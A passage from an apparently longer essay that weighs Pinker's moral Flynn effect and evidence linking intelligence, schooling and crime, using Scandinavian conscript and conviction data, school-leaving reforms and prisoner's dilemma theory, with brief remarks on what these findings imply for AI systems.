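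Pinker multiplies three points by ten decades to calculate that an average teenager of today would have scored 130 by the standards of 1910, and an average person of 1910 would score 70 by today's. A score of about 70 or lower is one of the usual criteria for intellectual disability, so half the adults of 1910 would have met it, yet those adults ran farms, railways and governments. In his lecture *Beyond the Flynn Effect*, Flynn rejects the conclusion that our ancestors were intellectually disabled. He says that their intelligence was anchored in everyday reality, and that we differ from them in using abstractions, logic and hypothetical cases to tackle formal problems.

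The figure of 130 is misleading too. Someone who scores 130 today usually does well on every part of the test, but the average person today would beat the average person of 1910 by a wide margin on some parts and hardly at all on others.

### Which abilities rose

Scores for vocabulary, arithmetic and general information have risen only slightly in most studies. The largest gains are in matrices, where you work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes and pick the missing piece, and in similarities, where you explain what two things have in common. Saying that dogs and rabbits are both mammals gets full marks. Someone in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, which is true but scores badly.

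Flynn thought that people had learned to see the world through "scientific spectacles". Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, retells one of Flynn's favourite examples in his *Reason* essay *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?* The psychologist Alexander Luria told illiterate peasants in the early Soviet Union to imagine that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and asked what colour the bears would be at the North Pole. They replied that they had only seen brown bears, but might believe an old man who had been there. They could reason well enough about things they knew, but would not reason from a made-up premise.

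The statistician Shalizi, reviewing Flynn's work, points out that the test rewards a very specific skill. An old item on the children's test asked what liberty and justice have in common. Children got two points for saying that both are ideals or moral rights, one point for saying both are freedom, and none for saying both are what we have in America. A child could learn to give the two-point answer without becoming a more just person.

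### Why many researchers doubt that general intelligence rose

If general intelligence (*g*) had risen and nothing else had changed, scores would have gone up most on the subtests that reflect *g* most closely. Giangrande and colleagues tested this by modelling a child's score on one subtest as

*Y* = *λF* + *αB* + *ρV* + *e*,

where *F* is the child's general ability, *λ* is how strongly the subtest reflects it, *B* is date of birth in decades, *V* is the version of the test and *e* is everything else. If the gains are all in general ability, then *α* and *ρ* are zero, because being born later helps a child only by raising *F*. At least one of them differed from zero in eight of the eleven subtests. Vocabulary rose by about three points a decade less than its link with *g* implied, and Coding, a speed test in which children copy symbols, rose by about three points more.

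The deviations were mostly modest, and the model's general factor still rose by 3.1 points a decade. A single factor also fitted the data rather poorly. Giangrande and colleagues reject the view that gains outside *g* are "hollow". A brain injury also does not lower every ability in proportion to *g*, but the damage is still important.

Norway has better data on this question because its army has used an unchanged test since 1954. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, found that the rise in scores up to 1993 came mostly from matrices, and did not attribute it to the general factor. In Austria, *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that the correlations between different tests weakened from 2005 to 2018 as scores rose, but *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* found no meaningful weakening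 among air force pilots and air traffic controllers.

Pinker accepts that the gains were in abstract reasoning rather than general intelligence, and his hypothesis requires only abstract reasoning. But this makes it harder for him to use evidence about individuals. Most studies of intelligence and crime compare people by overall IQ, and differences in overall IQ between people living at the same time are not the same as the gains in abstract reasoning since 1910.

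### What caused the gains, and why some countries lost them

Schooling is the most popular explanation for rising IQ scores. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018, from studies of some 600,000 people, that each extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. Another explanation is the growth of cognitively demanding jobs, which Flynn calculated were held by 3 per cent of Americans in 1900 and 35 per cent in 2000. Other candidates include better nutrition, fewer childhood infections, smaller families and less lead in the blood. The Dutch data count somewhat against nutrition, because conscripts who were in the womb or newly born during the famine of 1944 show no dip in scores. Practice with tests can explain only a little of the rise, since people who retake the same test usually gain five or six points.

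Flynn and the economist William Dickens proposed that the effects of small causes grow through feedback. A child who reasons slightly better gets into a more demanding class and later a more demanding job, and both improve their reasoning further. When this happens to everyone, people also have cleverer classmates and colleagues.

Genes cannot have changed fast enough to produce the rise, but some researchers have blamed them for a recent fall, on the theory that less able parents have more children. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, tested this on Norwegian men born from 1962 to 1991. Average scores rose for men born up to 1975 and fell for those born later. If the theory were right, the fall would appear between families but not among brothers, because younger brothers do not inherit worse genes than older ones. After adjusting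 for birth order and for the growing share of low-scoring men who had no recorded score, they found the same rise and fall among brothers as between families. In their summary, *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), they say they do not know which environmental causes were responsible.

Scores have fallen in other countries too. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites a review that found declines in seven European countries. In the United States, gains seem to have slowed, and *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (2024) estimated a gain of 1.2 points a decade on the latest adult Wechsler test. Some of the losses may reflect outdated questions. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a review of conscript testing, mentions old-fashioned vocabulary items and young people's reliance on digital tools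 for arithmetic.

### From abstract reasoning to less violence

Pinker's moral Flynn effect has several steps, starting with classification. A person used to grouping dogs and rabbits as mammals can more easily group neighbours and foreigners as human beings.

The same person can also take another's perspective, because that means reasoning from a false premise. Flynn and his brother used to challenge their father, who was born in 1885 and defended racial discrimination, by asking what he would think if his own skin turned black. He said it was the dumbest thing they had ever said, and asked whom they knew whose skin had turned black. Flynn remarked that modern racists never answer like that, but feel they have to show that their view is consistent.

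The next step is a general rule against hurting people. If I try to persuade you that it is wrong to hurt me, I have to give a reason, and that reason usually applies to you as well. Big Think's *Blogging Better Angels*, a review of Pinker's book, describes this as swapping the pronouns. The argument then extends from one person to a group, and then to all groups. In the last step, people who accept the rule commit less violence and support fewer wars and cruel punishments.

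Any of these steps can fail. Slave owners knew they would hate to be slaves but kept slaves anyway. A person can want not to be hurt without claiming that hurting others is wrong for everyone, and someone strong enough to ignore other people's arguments doesn't need to offer any. General rules don't always reduce violence either. Pinker himself thinks that people have killed more victims in the name of morality, in religious wars, revolutions and rough justice, than out of greed.

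Pinker's examples of past "moral stupidity" also fit poorly with the claim that better abstract reasoning led to moral improvement. He quotes Theodore Roosevelt's approval of killing American Indians and Winston Churchill's pleasure in colonial wars. Roosevelt had a Harvard degree and had written many books, and Churchill later won the Nobel Prize in Literature. Both men could reason abstractly. The later change was in what respectable people thought they could say and do to other races, and that can change without anyone's reasoning getting better.

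### Pinker's evidence and Shermer's stronger claim

Pinker relies mainly on evidence of differences between people and between countries. People who reason better commit fewer violent crimes, cooperate more in experimental games and are less racist and sexist, and better-educated countries have fewer civil wars. He is cautious about the moral Flynn effect itself, saying only that "the idea is not crazy".

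Shermer goes further. He believes that better abstract reasoning has produced better moral reasoning, especially about people outside our own families and communities. He cites a study by Ian Deary and colleagues in which British children with higher IQs at age ten held more anti-racist and socially liberal views at thirty. He also cites work by Heiner Rindermann, who found that countries with higher test scores in the 1960s and early 1970s were more democratic and law-abiding from 1991 to 2003, even after he allowed for their earlier prosperity. These results are about attitudes and institutions rather than violence, and they compare people or countries of the same period, so they cannot show that the rise in IQ scores over time had the same effect.

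Shermer bases the causal step on a 2013 experiment in which David Comer Kidd and Emanuele Castano had people read literary fiction and then tested how well they judged other people's emotions. The readers did better, and Shermer thinks this settles the direction of cause. But a large project led by Colin Camerer repeated the experiment in 2018 and did not find the effect. Even if it had, the experiment measured only skill at judging emotions, which also helps people swindle others.

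Shermer also counts support for free trade as a sign of moral improvement, which raises the question of who decides what counts as improvement. IdeaFestival's *Our broad, sober, rational, far-reaching sympathies* quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who found Pinker's book self-congratulatory on behalf of educated Western liberals. If educated liberals define moral progress as agreement with their own views, more education will nearly always produce it. Homicide is a fairer measure, since nearly everyone agrees that less of it is better. In 2015 Shermer made a testable forecast that the death penalty would disappear in the 2020s, but Amnesty International recorded more than 1,500 executions in 2024, the most in nine years.

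### Scores and murder since the 1950s

Men between 15 and 30 commit most violence, so the relevant scores are those of men who were that age at the time. If scores rose three points a decade, American men in that age group would have scored about nine points higher in 1990 than in 1960, but the homicide rate was nearly twice as high in 1990. The table compares several such periods, using approximate homicide figures.

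| Country and period | Test scores | Homicide rate |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 1952 to 1982 | up 21 points | roughly doubled |
| United States, 1960 to 1990 | up about 9 points | rose from 5.1 to 9.4 per 100,000 |
| United States, 1991 to 2014 | still rising, probably more slowly | fell from 9.8 to 4.4 per 100,000 |
| Norway, early 1990s to 2010s | falling | roughly halved |
| Finland, late 1990s to 2010s | falling | roughly halved |

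The Dutch case is especially hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because the conscripts' test measured abstract reasoning and their gains were among the fastest anywhere. In Norway, scores were falling from one birth year to the next among men who were aged 15 to 30 in 2006, yet murder was rarer than it had been around 1990. The main exception was 2011, when Anders Behring Breivik murdered 77 people.

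None of this rules out a modest effect. Suppose the whole 30-point rise had halved violence, with each point contributing equally. Nine points would then have cut homicide by about 19 per cent, and a large generation of young men, the drug trade and weaker policing could easily have hidden that drop. Danish conscripts lost about 1.5 points between 1998 and 2004. On the same assumption, that loss would raise homicide by 3.5 per cent, or about two extra killings a year in a country that has around fifty, which is too small a change to detect.

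A very large effect is harder to defend. If a 30-point rise in IQ had cut violence tenfold, the nine-point rise between 1960 and 1990 would have halved it. Other causes would then have had to multiply American homicide by almost four over those years to produce the rate police recorded. Scores also change far too slowly to explain sudden movements such as the jump of nearly 30 per cent in American homicide in 2020.

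The fall in Norwegian IQ scores is a weaker test of Pinker's claim than it looks, because Nordmo and colleagues attribute it mainly to the word and number tests, not to matrices. The abilities that Pinker thinks make people more moral may hardly have declined. They may have declined elsewhere. Research quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2019) suggests that large losses in formal reasoning can accompany gains in more concrete kinds.

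Pinker can also say that he uses the moral Flynn effect chiefly to explain the peace between great powers and the campaigns for the rights of minorities, women, children and animals, rather than the decline in murder. Racist attitudes did decline in the United States while street crime was rising. But he does not attribute every improvement in this area to better reasoning. The number of American men killed by wives and girlfriends has fallen sixfold since the 1970s, and he credits shelters and restraining orders, which gave abused women another way to escape.

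### Why two long trends prove little

Any two quantities that change steadily over a century will be strongly correlated. If one rises in a straight line and the other falls in a straight line, the correlation is exactly −1, whatever they measure. IQ scores rose during the twentieth century and the world record time for the mile fell, but nobody thinks higher IQ scores made people run faster. If both series only drift in one direction, a hundred yearly figures provide little more evidence than a single observation.

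Many other changes since 1910 could have both raised IQ scores and reduced violence. Countries became richer and healthier, families became smaller, and governments gained more control over their territory. Lead, for example, damages children's intelligence, and some economists think that removing it from petrol also reduced crime by making young people less impulsive. If they are right, scores would rise and crime would fall even if better reasoning had no effect on violence. Big Think's *Steven Pinker on Reason and the Decline of Violence* raises a broader version of this worry. If reason in Pinker's sense is a set of norms that cultures build up and pass on, the same history may have produced both better reasoning and more humane feelings. In his lectures, Flynn also mentioned other influences on the decline of violence, including the retreat of colonialism and the greater need to cooperate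 in cities.

A better test would compare changes rather than levels, to see whether violence fell fastest where and when abstract reasoning improved fastest. Flynn reported rapid gains in Kenya and slow ones in Brazil and Sudan, but those countries also differ in almost every other way. Researchers could get stronger evidence from Norway by linking conscripts' matrix scores to criminal records and comparing brothers, to see whether the one born in a higher-scoring year was convicted of violence less often. Bratsberg and Rogeberg did not look at crime. The best test would be an experiment that taught some pupils, chosen at random, to reason about hypothetical cases, and then tracked how they treated people over several years. Without such evidence, the moral Flynn effect is a plausible contributor to changes in attitude but a poor explanation of rises and falls in murder rates.

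### Habits of thought and machines

In *The march of reason*, Flynn distinguishes measuring intelligence, which means comparing individuals of one time and place, from measuring cognitive progress, which means finding out whether people can now use reason on a wider range of problems than their ancestors could, including moral problems. If school and modern work produced the IQ gains, then the twentieth century shows what people with much the same brains can learn to do. The argument from human evidence needs to show what happens when raw ability increases, and those gains would not show that.

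For AI, what a system learns would then matter more than how capable it is. A language model trains on text by people who take hypothetical cases seriously and regard strangers as fellow human beings, so it may pick up these habits along with everything else. This gives some reason for hope, but it depends on the training, and greater capability would not add to it. Any good model can already identify what dogs and rabbits have in common. Taking hypothetical cases seriously also affected humans because they had something at stake. The question Flynn put to his father is uncomfortable for a person who would hate to suffer discrimination and does not want to look like a hypocrite, but a machine could answer it flawlessly without either concern.

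## Intelligence, schooling and crime

Pinker and Hall both rely on a link between higher intelligence and less crime. The evidence for this link is much better than the evidence connecting rising test scores with falling murder rates, mainly because Sweden and Finland tested most of their young men for military service and kept national crime registers. Researchers can match a man's score to his criminal record and follow him for years.

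### Scores and convictions in Sweden and Finland

In *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) studied 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. They took each man's score on the army's intelligence test at about 18 and checked whether a court had convicted him of a violent offence between 1973 and 2009. By 2009 the men were about 34 to 48 years old. Violent offences included homicide, assault, robbery, arson, kidnapping and threats, but not sexual offences, which may have different causes.

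The army grouped the scores into nine bands with an average of 5. Each band is half a standard deviation wide, or 7.5 IQ points, except that the two end bands are open. Frisell and colleagues fitted the curve

*P* = Φ(*a* − 0.19*s*),

where *P* is the chance of at least one violent conviction, *s* is the band, *a* sets the overall level and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Among the full brothers in the data, 6.6 per cent had a violent conviction. Together with the slope of −0.19, that rate implies roughly these chances:

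| Band | Equivalent IQ | Chance of a violent conviction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 74 | 21% |
| 3 | 81 to 89 | 11% |
| 5 | 96 to 104 | 6% |
| 7 | 111 to 119 | 2.5% |
| 9 | above 126 | 1% |

These numbers come from the fitted curve, not from counting the men in each band, and the curve slightly overstates the rates at both ends. Still, you would expect about 21 of every 100 men in the lowest band, and one of every 100 in the highest, to have a conviction for violence.

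Despite that large difference, a test score is not a good guide to who is violent. About four out of five men in the lowest band never had a violent conviction. Because most people score near the average, about half of the convicted men came from band 4 or higher. Hall called the correlation strong, but the Swedish result is only about −0.18 as an ordinary correlation. A correlation with something as rare as a violent conviction can't be very large.

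*Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues, 2015) is a similar study of Finnish men born in 1987, using nine official measures of crime. The psychologist James Thompson (2015), in *Dull minds and criminal acts*, gives the sample as 21,513 men and quotes the main result, that men in the lowest three of nine intelligence bands were 3.6 times as likely as men in the highest three to have a felony conviction by the age of 21. The Swedish curve implies a bigger gap between the same bands, about 14 per cent against 2 per cent, but the Swedish data cover only violence and follow the men for much longer.

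In the Finnish data, crime fell in an almost straight line as verbal, mathematical or spatial scores rose, except at the ends. Men in the second-lowest band offended slightly more than those in the lowest, and crime levelled off or rose slightly among the highest scorers. A commenter on James Thompson's post adds that men who were exempted from the army or chose civilian service never took the test, so the sample probably leaves out many of the least able.

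### Comparing brothers

Poverty or a bad home might explain part of this link. When Frisell and colleagues adjusted for family income, town size and whether a single mother headed the household, the slope hardly changed, from −0.19 to −0.18. Census records don't cover neglect, drinking or harsh discipline, so they also compared brothers to account for such things.

Suppose neglect lowers the scores of both sons in a family and makes both more violent, while intelligence itself has no effect. Boys from neglectful homes would then have low scores and many convictions, but within each home the lower-scoring brother would be no more likely to have a conviction than the other. If intelligence does have an effect, the lower-scoring brother should be convicted more often.

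Among 119,195 pairs of full brothers who grew up together, the brother with the lower score tended to have the higher risk of violence, but the slope was only −0.10, about half the size of the slope across all men. The slope shrank less among half-brothers, to −0.13 if they grew up together and −0.16 if they grew up apart. The association was therefore weaker the more of their upbringing two brothers shared, which suggests that something in the home contributes both to low scores and to violence. If −0.10 were the true effect of ability, and the average man's risk stayed at 6 per cent, the risk would run from about 12 per cent in the lowest band to a little over 2 per cent in the highest, a fivefold difference instead of a twentyfold one.

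Some of the drop is an artefact of imperfect tests, because brothers tend to have similar scores, so a gap between them is more likely than a gap between strangers to come from a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep. Let *b* be the slope across all men, *r* the reliability of the test (the share of the variation in scores that isn't error) and *c* the correlation between brothers' scores. Even with no confounding at all, the slope between brothers should shrink to

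(*b* / *r*) × (*r* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

The full brothers' scores had a correlation of 0.49. The expected slope is −0.17 if the reliability was 0.9 and −0.14 if it was 0.8. The observed slope is roughly 60 to 70 per cent of those values. Frisell and colleagues conclude that most of the association is not due to the childhood environment, which seems right. Two earlier sibling studies found no significant link within families, but they were far smaller, with 105 delinquents in one and 411 children in the other.

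The association that remains when brothers are compared may not be an effect of intelligence. Full brothers differ in many of their genes, so the one who inherits a lower score may also inherit more impulsiveness, and comparing brothers can't separate the two. Some of the convictions also came before the test at 18, since Swedish courts can convict people from the age of 15. Crime may therefore have lowered some boys' scores, for example if they skipped school to commit it.

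The half-brothers were about twice as likely as full brothers to have a violent conviction (14.1 per cent against 6.6), but their average ability score was only half a band lower. On the fitted curve, a difference that small would raise the rate from 6.6 to about 8 per cent, so most of the gap must come from other differences between these families.

### Whether clever offenders escape conviction

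All these figures are for convictions, which a clever man may be better at avoiding. He may plan more carefully, say less to the police or afford a better lawyer. One commenter on James Thompson's post, who claims a high IQ and several brushes with the police, says he talked his way out of most of them and hired an expensive lawyer for two. Frisell and colleagues think some of the association they found probably arises this way, because less able offenders may be easier to identify and may do worse under questioning.

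The whole association would be hard to explain this way. If men in every band were equally violent, a violent man in the highest band would have to be about one-twentieth as likely as one in the lowest to be convicted even once over two or three decades. Victims often know who attacked them, and a violent man usually attacks more than once.

A better check is to ask people what they have done. In 1988, Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva compared two groups of teenagers in Dunedin, New Zealand, who admitted to delinquency: those with police records and those without. If the police mainly caught the less intelligent ones, those without records should have had higher IQs. Moffitt and Silva found no significant difference between the two groups, and both scored lower than teenagers who were not delinquent. People forget, boast and lie when reporting their own behavior, but self-reports don't depend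 on whether the police made an arrest. In *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, the psychologist Stewart-Williams accepts that more intelligent criminals are better at evading arrest, but thinks more intelligent people appear less often in crime statistics mainly because they commit fewer crimes.

### Very high IQs

The Swedish test puts everyone above about 126 into one band, so it can't show whether crime continues to fall at much higher scores. In *Criminal Genius* (2016), the criminologist James Oleson describes one of the few attempts to find out. He asked 465 people with IQs of 130 or more (average 148.7) whether they had committed any of 72 offences, from abusing privileges at work to homicide, and compared them with 756 people whose average IQ was 115.4. The high-IQ group was more likely to report having committed offences, and reported committing them more often.

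The difference extended beyond petty crimes. Oleson and Chappell's *Self-reported violent offending among subjects with genius-level IQ scores* covers eight acts it classes as violent, including robbery, serious assault, kidnapping and homicide, and the high-IQ group again reported higher rates. The eight also include attempted suicide and carrying a concealed weapon, which are not attacks on anyone else.

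White-collar crime clearly rises with IQ. On Oleson's trend line, the share of people who had committed such offences increases by about three percentage points for every ten points of IQ, from roughly 53 per cent at an IQ of 100 to 79 per cent at 190. The offences include copying copyrighted material, misreporting on tax forms and illegally manipulating financial accounts. Part of the rise may reflect opportunity, because people need access to a company's accounts to falsify them.

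Oleson's sample is too unrepresentative to establish that very intelligent people are more criminal. He recruited members of a society for the top 0.1 per cent of scorers, people from elite universities, and prisoners in the United States and Britain. Including prisoners helps in studying clever criminals, but it inflates the crime rate. He surveyed the high-IQ group in 1997 and the comparison group in 2004. He also estimated some IQs from education, occupation or membership of a group instead of tests. People who answer a postal questionnaire about their crimes may be unusually keen to describe them.

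Oleson's results do show how little anyone knows about the top of the range, where the argument from human evidence most needs data. If you extend the Swedish curve to an IQ of 200, the chance of a violent conviction falls to about 1 in 50,000. Nobody has observed that rate, and the estimate assumes that the slope stays the same for more than seventy IQ points beyond the start of the highest band. The Finnish data flatten at the top, and Oleson's results run opposite to the Swedish trend.

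### Using school-leaving laws as experiments

Prisoners tend to have less schooling than other people. *The Effect of Education on Criminal Convictions and Incarceration* (Hjalmarsson, Holmlund and Lindquist, 2011) cites figures showing that 41 per cent of American inmates in 1997 had not finished high school, compared with 18 per cent of adults. In Britain in 2001, 2.57 per cent of men aged 21 to 25 with no qualifications were in prison, compared with 0.3 per cent of those with some. These gaps don't show that school prevents crime, because boys who leave school early may already be troubled, impatient or in trouble with the police.

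A change in the school-leaving age can help separate cause from selection. If a law raises the age from 15 to 16 for everyone born from January 1960 onwards, a boy born in December 1959 can leave at 15, while a boy born a few weeks later has to stay. Boys born just before and just after the cutoff don't otherwise differ systematically, so if the slightly younger ones later commit fewer crimes, the extra schooling is probably responsible.

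Most pupils would have stayed on anyway, so the average increase in schooling is much less than a year. Researchers allow for this by dividing the change in crime by the change in schooling. If a reform adds 0.28 years on average and cuts convictions by 1.9 per cent, a full year cuts them by 1.9 / 0.28, or about 6.8 per cent. This works only if the law affects crime through schooling alone and governments did not time it to coincide with other changes that affect crime.

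The result also applies only to pupils who stayed in school because the law made them. These are mostly teenagers who wanted to leave, so they are more likely than others to get into trouble. Because the studies measure how a ninth or tenth year of school affects these pupils, they can't show how a doctorate affects gifted students.

Lochner and Moretti (2004), in *The Effect of Education on Crime*, were the first to use this method convincingly on crime. They compared American men who had grown up under different state laws. An extra year of schooling lowered the chance of being in prison by 0.10 percentage points for white men and 0.37 points for black men. Finishing high school lowered it by about 0.76 and 3.4 points respectively. When average schooling in a state rose by a year, arrests for violent and property crime fell by 11 to 12 per cent. They also examined young people's accounts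 of their own behaviour in a national survey, and concluded that schooling had changed how much crime they committed, not just their chance of arrest.

Sweden provided an unusually good test because it introduced its reform gradually. In 1948 a parliamentary committee proposed lengthening compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, but wanted a trial first. Fourteen municipalities started in 1949, and others joined over the following years. Men of the same age could therefore go through different school systems and then compete for the same jobs. Because the municipalities had volunteered, Hjalmarsson and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between them and for each municipality's own trend. After those adjustments, parents' education did not predict which children went through the new system. The reform added 0.28 years of schooling for men and 0.16 for women.

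The published version, Hjalmarsson, Holmlund and Lindquist (2015), used a much larger sample and more than thirty years of crime records. An extra year of schooling reduced men's likelihood of being convicted by 6.7 per cent and of being sentenced to prison by 15.5 per cent. The paper found no significant effect for women, although the 2011 version had reported an 11 per cent drop in their convictions. The Swedish reform also kept pupils of different abilities together for longer and introduced English in the fifth year, so the extra time in school may not be the only cause.

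More recent laws seem to work differently. Bell, Costa and Machin (2022), in *Why does education reduce crime?*, examined changes to school-leaving laws in the United States, mostly since 1980. Their 2018 working paper covers thirty reforms and compares men born up to five years before and after the first birth year each reform affected. Arrests of men aged 15 to 24 fell by about 6 per cent, or nearer 4 per cent when each state was compared with a weighted mix of similar states. Only Texas lowered the leaving age, in 1985, and arrests there rose by about 9 per cent, as you would expect if keeping teenagers in school prevents crime.

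### Higher wages and more to lose

Economists usually explain these results with a model that Gary Becker published in 1968. In the model, people commit a crime if they expect to gain more from it than they lose, and schooling raises the expected loss by giving them better jobs. Suppose a burglary brings in $1,000 and carries a 10 per cent chance of six months in prison. The average loss in wages is $600 for a man who earns $12,000 a year and $3,000 for a man who earns $60,000, so only the first would expect to profit from the burglary.

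This explanation fits the older American reforms, which raised both education and wages, but not the newer ones. *Crime, compulsory schooling laws and education* (Bell, Costa and Machin, 2016) found that recent laws reduced crime but had a weak and sometimes non-existent effect on how much education people completed. In the 2018 paper, the reforms cut the high-school dropout rate by only half a percentage point and had essentially no effect on wages, yet men aged 19 to 24 had 3 to 4 per cent fewer arrests.

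Even where wages matter, society may gain less than each graduate does. In *Crime and Sheepskins*, the economist Bryan Caplan points out that in Lochner and Moretti's figures, about two thirds of the fall in imprisonment comes in the graduation year. If a year of learning made people law-abiding, the final year shouldn't matter so much more than the year before. Caplan thinks the diploma keeps graduates out of prison by showing employers that they are better than other applicants. In that case, giving everyone a diploma would not have the same effect, because it would no longer distinguish anyone. This is a real example of the problem with step 3 of the argument.

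The wage explanation also requires an agent that others will employ and can punish. If the chance of arrest in the burglary example falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the expected losses drop to $60 and $300, and the burglary pays for both men. Greater ability can also make a crime more profitable, and schooling seems to reduce the crimes that are least useful to educated people. Cano-Urbina and Lochner (2016), in *The Effect of Education and School Quality on Female Crime*, found that schooling reduced American women's arrests for violent and property crime but not for white-collar crime. Lochner's earlier estimate of schooling's effect on white-collar crime was positive, but too uncertain to support a conclusion.

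### Time spent in class

Teenagers have fewer chances to steal cars or sell drugs while they are in a classroom. Criminologists call this incapacitation, a term they also use for the effect of imprisoning offenders. In the United States, the newer laws raised school attendance among 16- to 18-year-olds by about five percentage points, and total arrests fell most at the ages when the laws kept people in school. Property crime followed this pattern closely and fell little at later ages. *Education and criminal behavior* (2015) reports a similar result for a Swedish reform that made upper-secondary education longer and more general. Property crime fell mainly in the third year after enrolment, when the new programme kept pupils in school. Violent crime did not fall significantly.

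The later fall in arrests needs another explanation, and Bell and colleagues propose one they call dynamic incapacitation. A boy who stays out of trouble until 18 has no criminal record to put off employers and has had less practice at crime. Arrests of American men peak at 18 and then decline, so a few supervised years cover much of the period when arrests are most common.

They tested this idea with data on individuals from Queensland, Australia, where a 2006 reform required 16- and 17-year-olds to be in education, training or work. The chance that the police would accuse someone of an offence by the age of 23 fell by 18 per cent. Among people with no offence during their school years, the chance of offending between 18 and 23 fell by 24 per cent, compared with 6.6 per cent among those who had already offended. The 24 per cent fall occurred even though the reform must have kept some teenagers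 at high risk of offending from doing so during their school years. This added them to the group with no early offences, which should have made that group's later record worse.

Of the explanations economists have proposed for how school reforms since 1980 affected crime, time in class has the best support. This mechanism has little to do with intelligence or moral understanding, since a youth club with strict attendance rules might achieve much the same. It works because adults can keep a teenager in a particular building and because people tend to grow out of crime. An agent that nobody can supervise, or whose temptations don't fade with age, would not benefit in the same way.

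### Patience and self-control

Lochner and Moretti suggest that school may teach people to be patient, so they give more weight to a prison sentence that is months or years away. Stewart-Williams similarly thinks IQ is linked to crime because more intelligent people have more self-control, foresee long-term consequences better and have better alternatives to crime.

This is a plausible explanation for the finding about the Swedish brothers, who mostly shared a family background. But none of the reform studies measured patience, and Frisell and colleagues treat impulsiveness as a possible cause of the association, with intelligence playing no part.

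Patience restrains people who would otherwise act on anger or greed and regret it when caught, but it is also useful to criminals. Someone who plans a fraud over five years needs plenty of self-control, and foresight will stop them only if they expect to be punished. The average violent offender is impulsive, so the data mostly show what happens when impulsive people become less impulsive, and include very little about calm people with bad intentions.

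### Better reasoning and changed values

Schooling could also reduce crime by making people more intelligent. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob estimated that each extra year of education adds one to five IQ points. If violent convictions fall with IQ as they do between Swedish brothers, each year of school would reduce them by between about 2.5 and 12 per cent. The 6.7 per cent fall in all convictions after the Swedish reform lies within that range, so greater intelligence could in principle account for it.

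Other reforms fit this idea less well. Britain raised its school leaving age to 15 in 1947 and to 16 in 1973. Hjalmarsson and colleagues describe work on these changes by Stephen Machin, Olivier Marie and Sunčica Vujić, who found that education reduced property crime but found no significant effect on violence. If the extra schooling made people less violent by making them more intelligent, violence should have fallen too. But the British work could have missed a small effect, and the 2011 Swedish paper did find 13 per cent fewer violent convictions for each extra year of school.

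The argument from human evidence would be strongest if schooling changed what people care about. Hjalmarsson and colleagues mention that school might make pupils feel part of a wider society or surround them with friends who disapprove of crime, but neither they nor the American researchers measured anyone's values. The best hint of such a change in the American data is that arrests for violence fell after people had left school, when nobody was supervising them, and violence seldom earns money. But a man may avoid a fight because he cares about the other person or because he now has a clean record to protect, and the arrest rate would be the same in either case. The white-collar results count against a general improvement in honesty, since someone who had come to care about not harming others would also be less willing to defraud them.

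Any such change in values would also depend on the people around them. Pupils learn to get along with classmates who can hit back, exclude them or become their friends, and they later live among people of roughly equal power. Costas Meghir, Mårten Palme and Marieke Schnabel found that sons whose fathers had gone through the Swedish reform's new schools were 2.5 per cent less likely to have a conviction. Meghir, Palme and Schnabel attribute this to better parenting and more investment in children, but an AI has no parents to provide either.

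## Intelligence and cooperation in experimental games

Laboratory games played for money can separate concern for others from self-interest better than criminal records can, because the experimenter decides how much a player gains by treating a partner badly and whether the partner can retaliate. Pinker (2011) listed one of these experiments among his sources in *Taming the devil within us*. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, he used it, along with a survey of older experiments, to suggest that a society that becomes smarter may also become more cooperative.

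### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of the experiments use some version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In this standard example, your payoff comes first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If your partner cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If your partner defects, you get 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Someone who only wants money should therefore defect whatever they expect their partner to do. Two such players get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 by cooperating.

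Repetition can give a selfish player a reason to cooperate. Suppose that after every round there is a chance *δ* of another round with the same partner, and that both players use a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. Economists call the four payoffs *T* (the temptation to defect, here 5), *R* (the reward for mutual cooperation, 3), *P* (the punishment for mutual defection, 1) and *S* (the sucker's payoff, 0). The game lasts 1/(1 − *δ*) rounds on average, so a player who keeps cooperating expects to earn *R*/(1 − *δ*). A player who defects now gets *T* once and *P* in every later round. Cooperating pays at least as well if

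*R* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* + *δP* / (1 − *δ*),

which simplifies to

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

With these payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. If the chance of another round is 0.75, the game lasts four rounds on average, and a cooperator expects 12 points while a player who defects from the start expects 8. If the chance is 0.25, the cooperator expects 4 points and the defector about 5.3. In a single-round game, *δ* is zero, so a selfish player has no future earnings to protect.

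Cooperation of this kind depends on the threat of retaliation. If mutual defection gave each player 2 instead of 1, the threat would be milder and the threshold would rise to two thirds. A player who could remove the other from the game would face no threat at all. A known last round also undermines cooperation, because nobody can punish a defection in it. Both players should then defect in the last round, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start. Even when the chance of another round is high enough, cooperation isn't guaranteed, because if your partner always defects, you can do no better than always defect too.

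### Two reasons to cooperate

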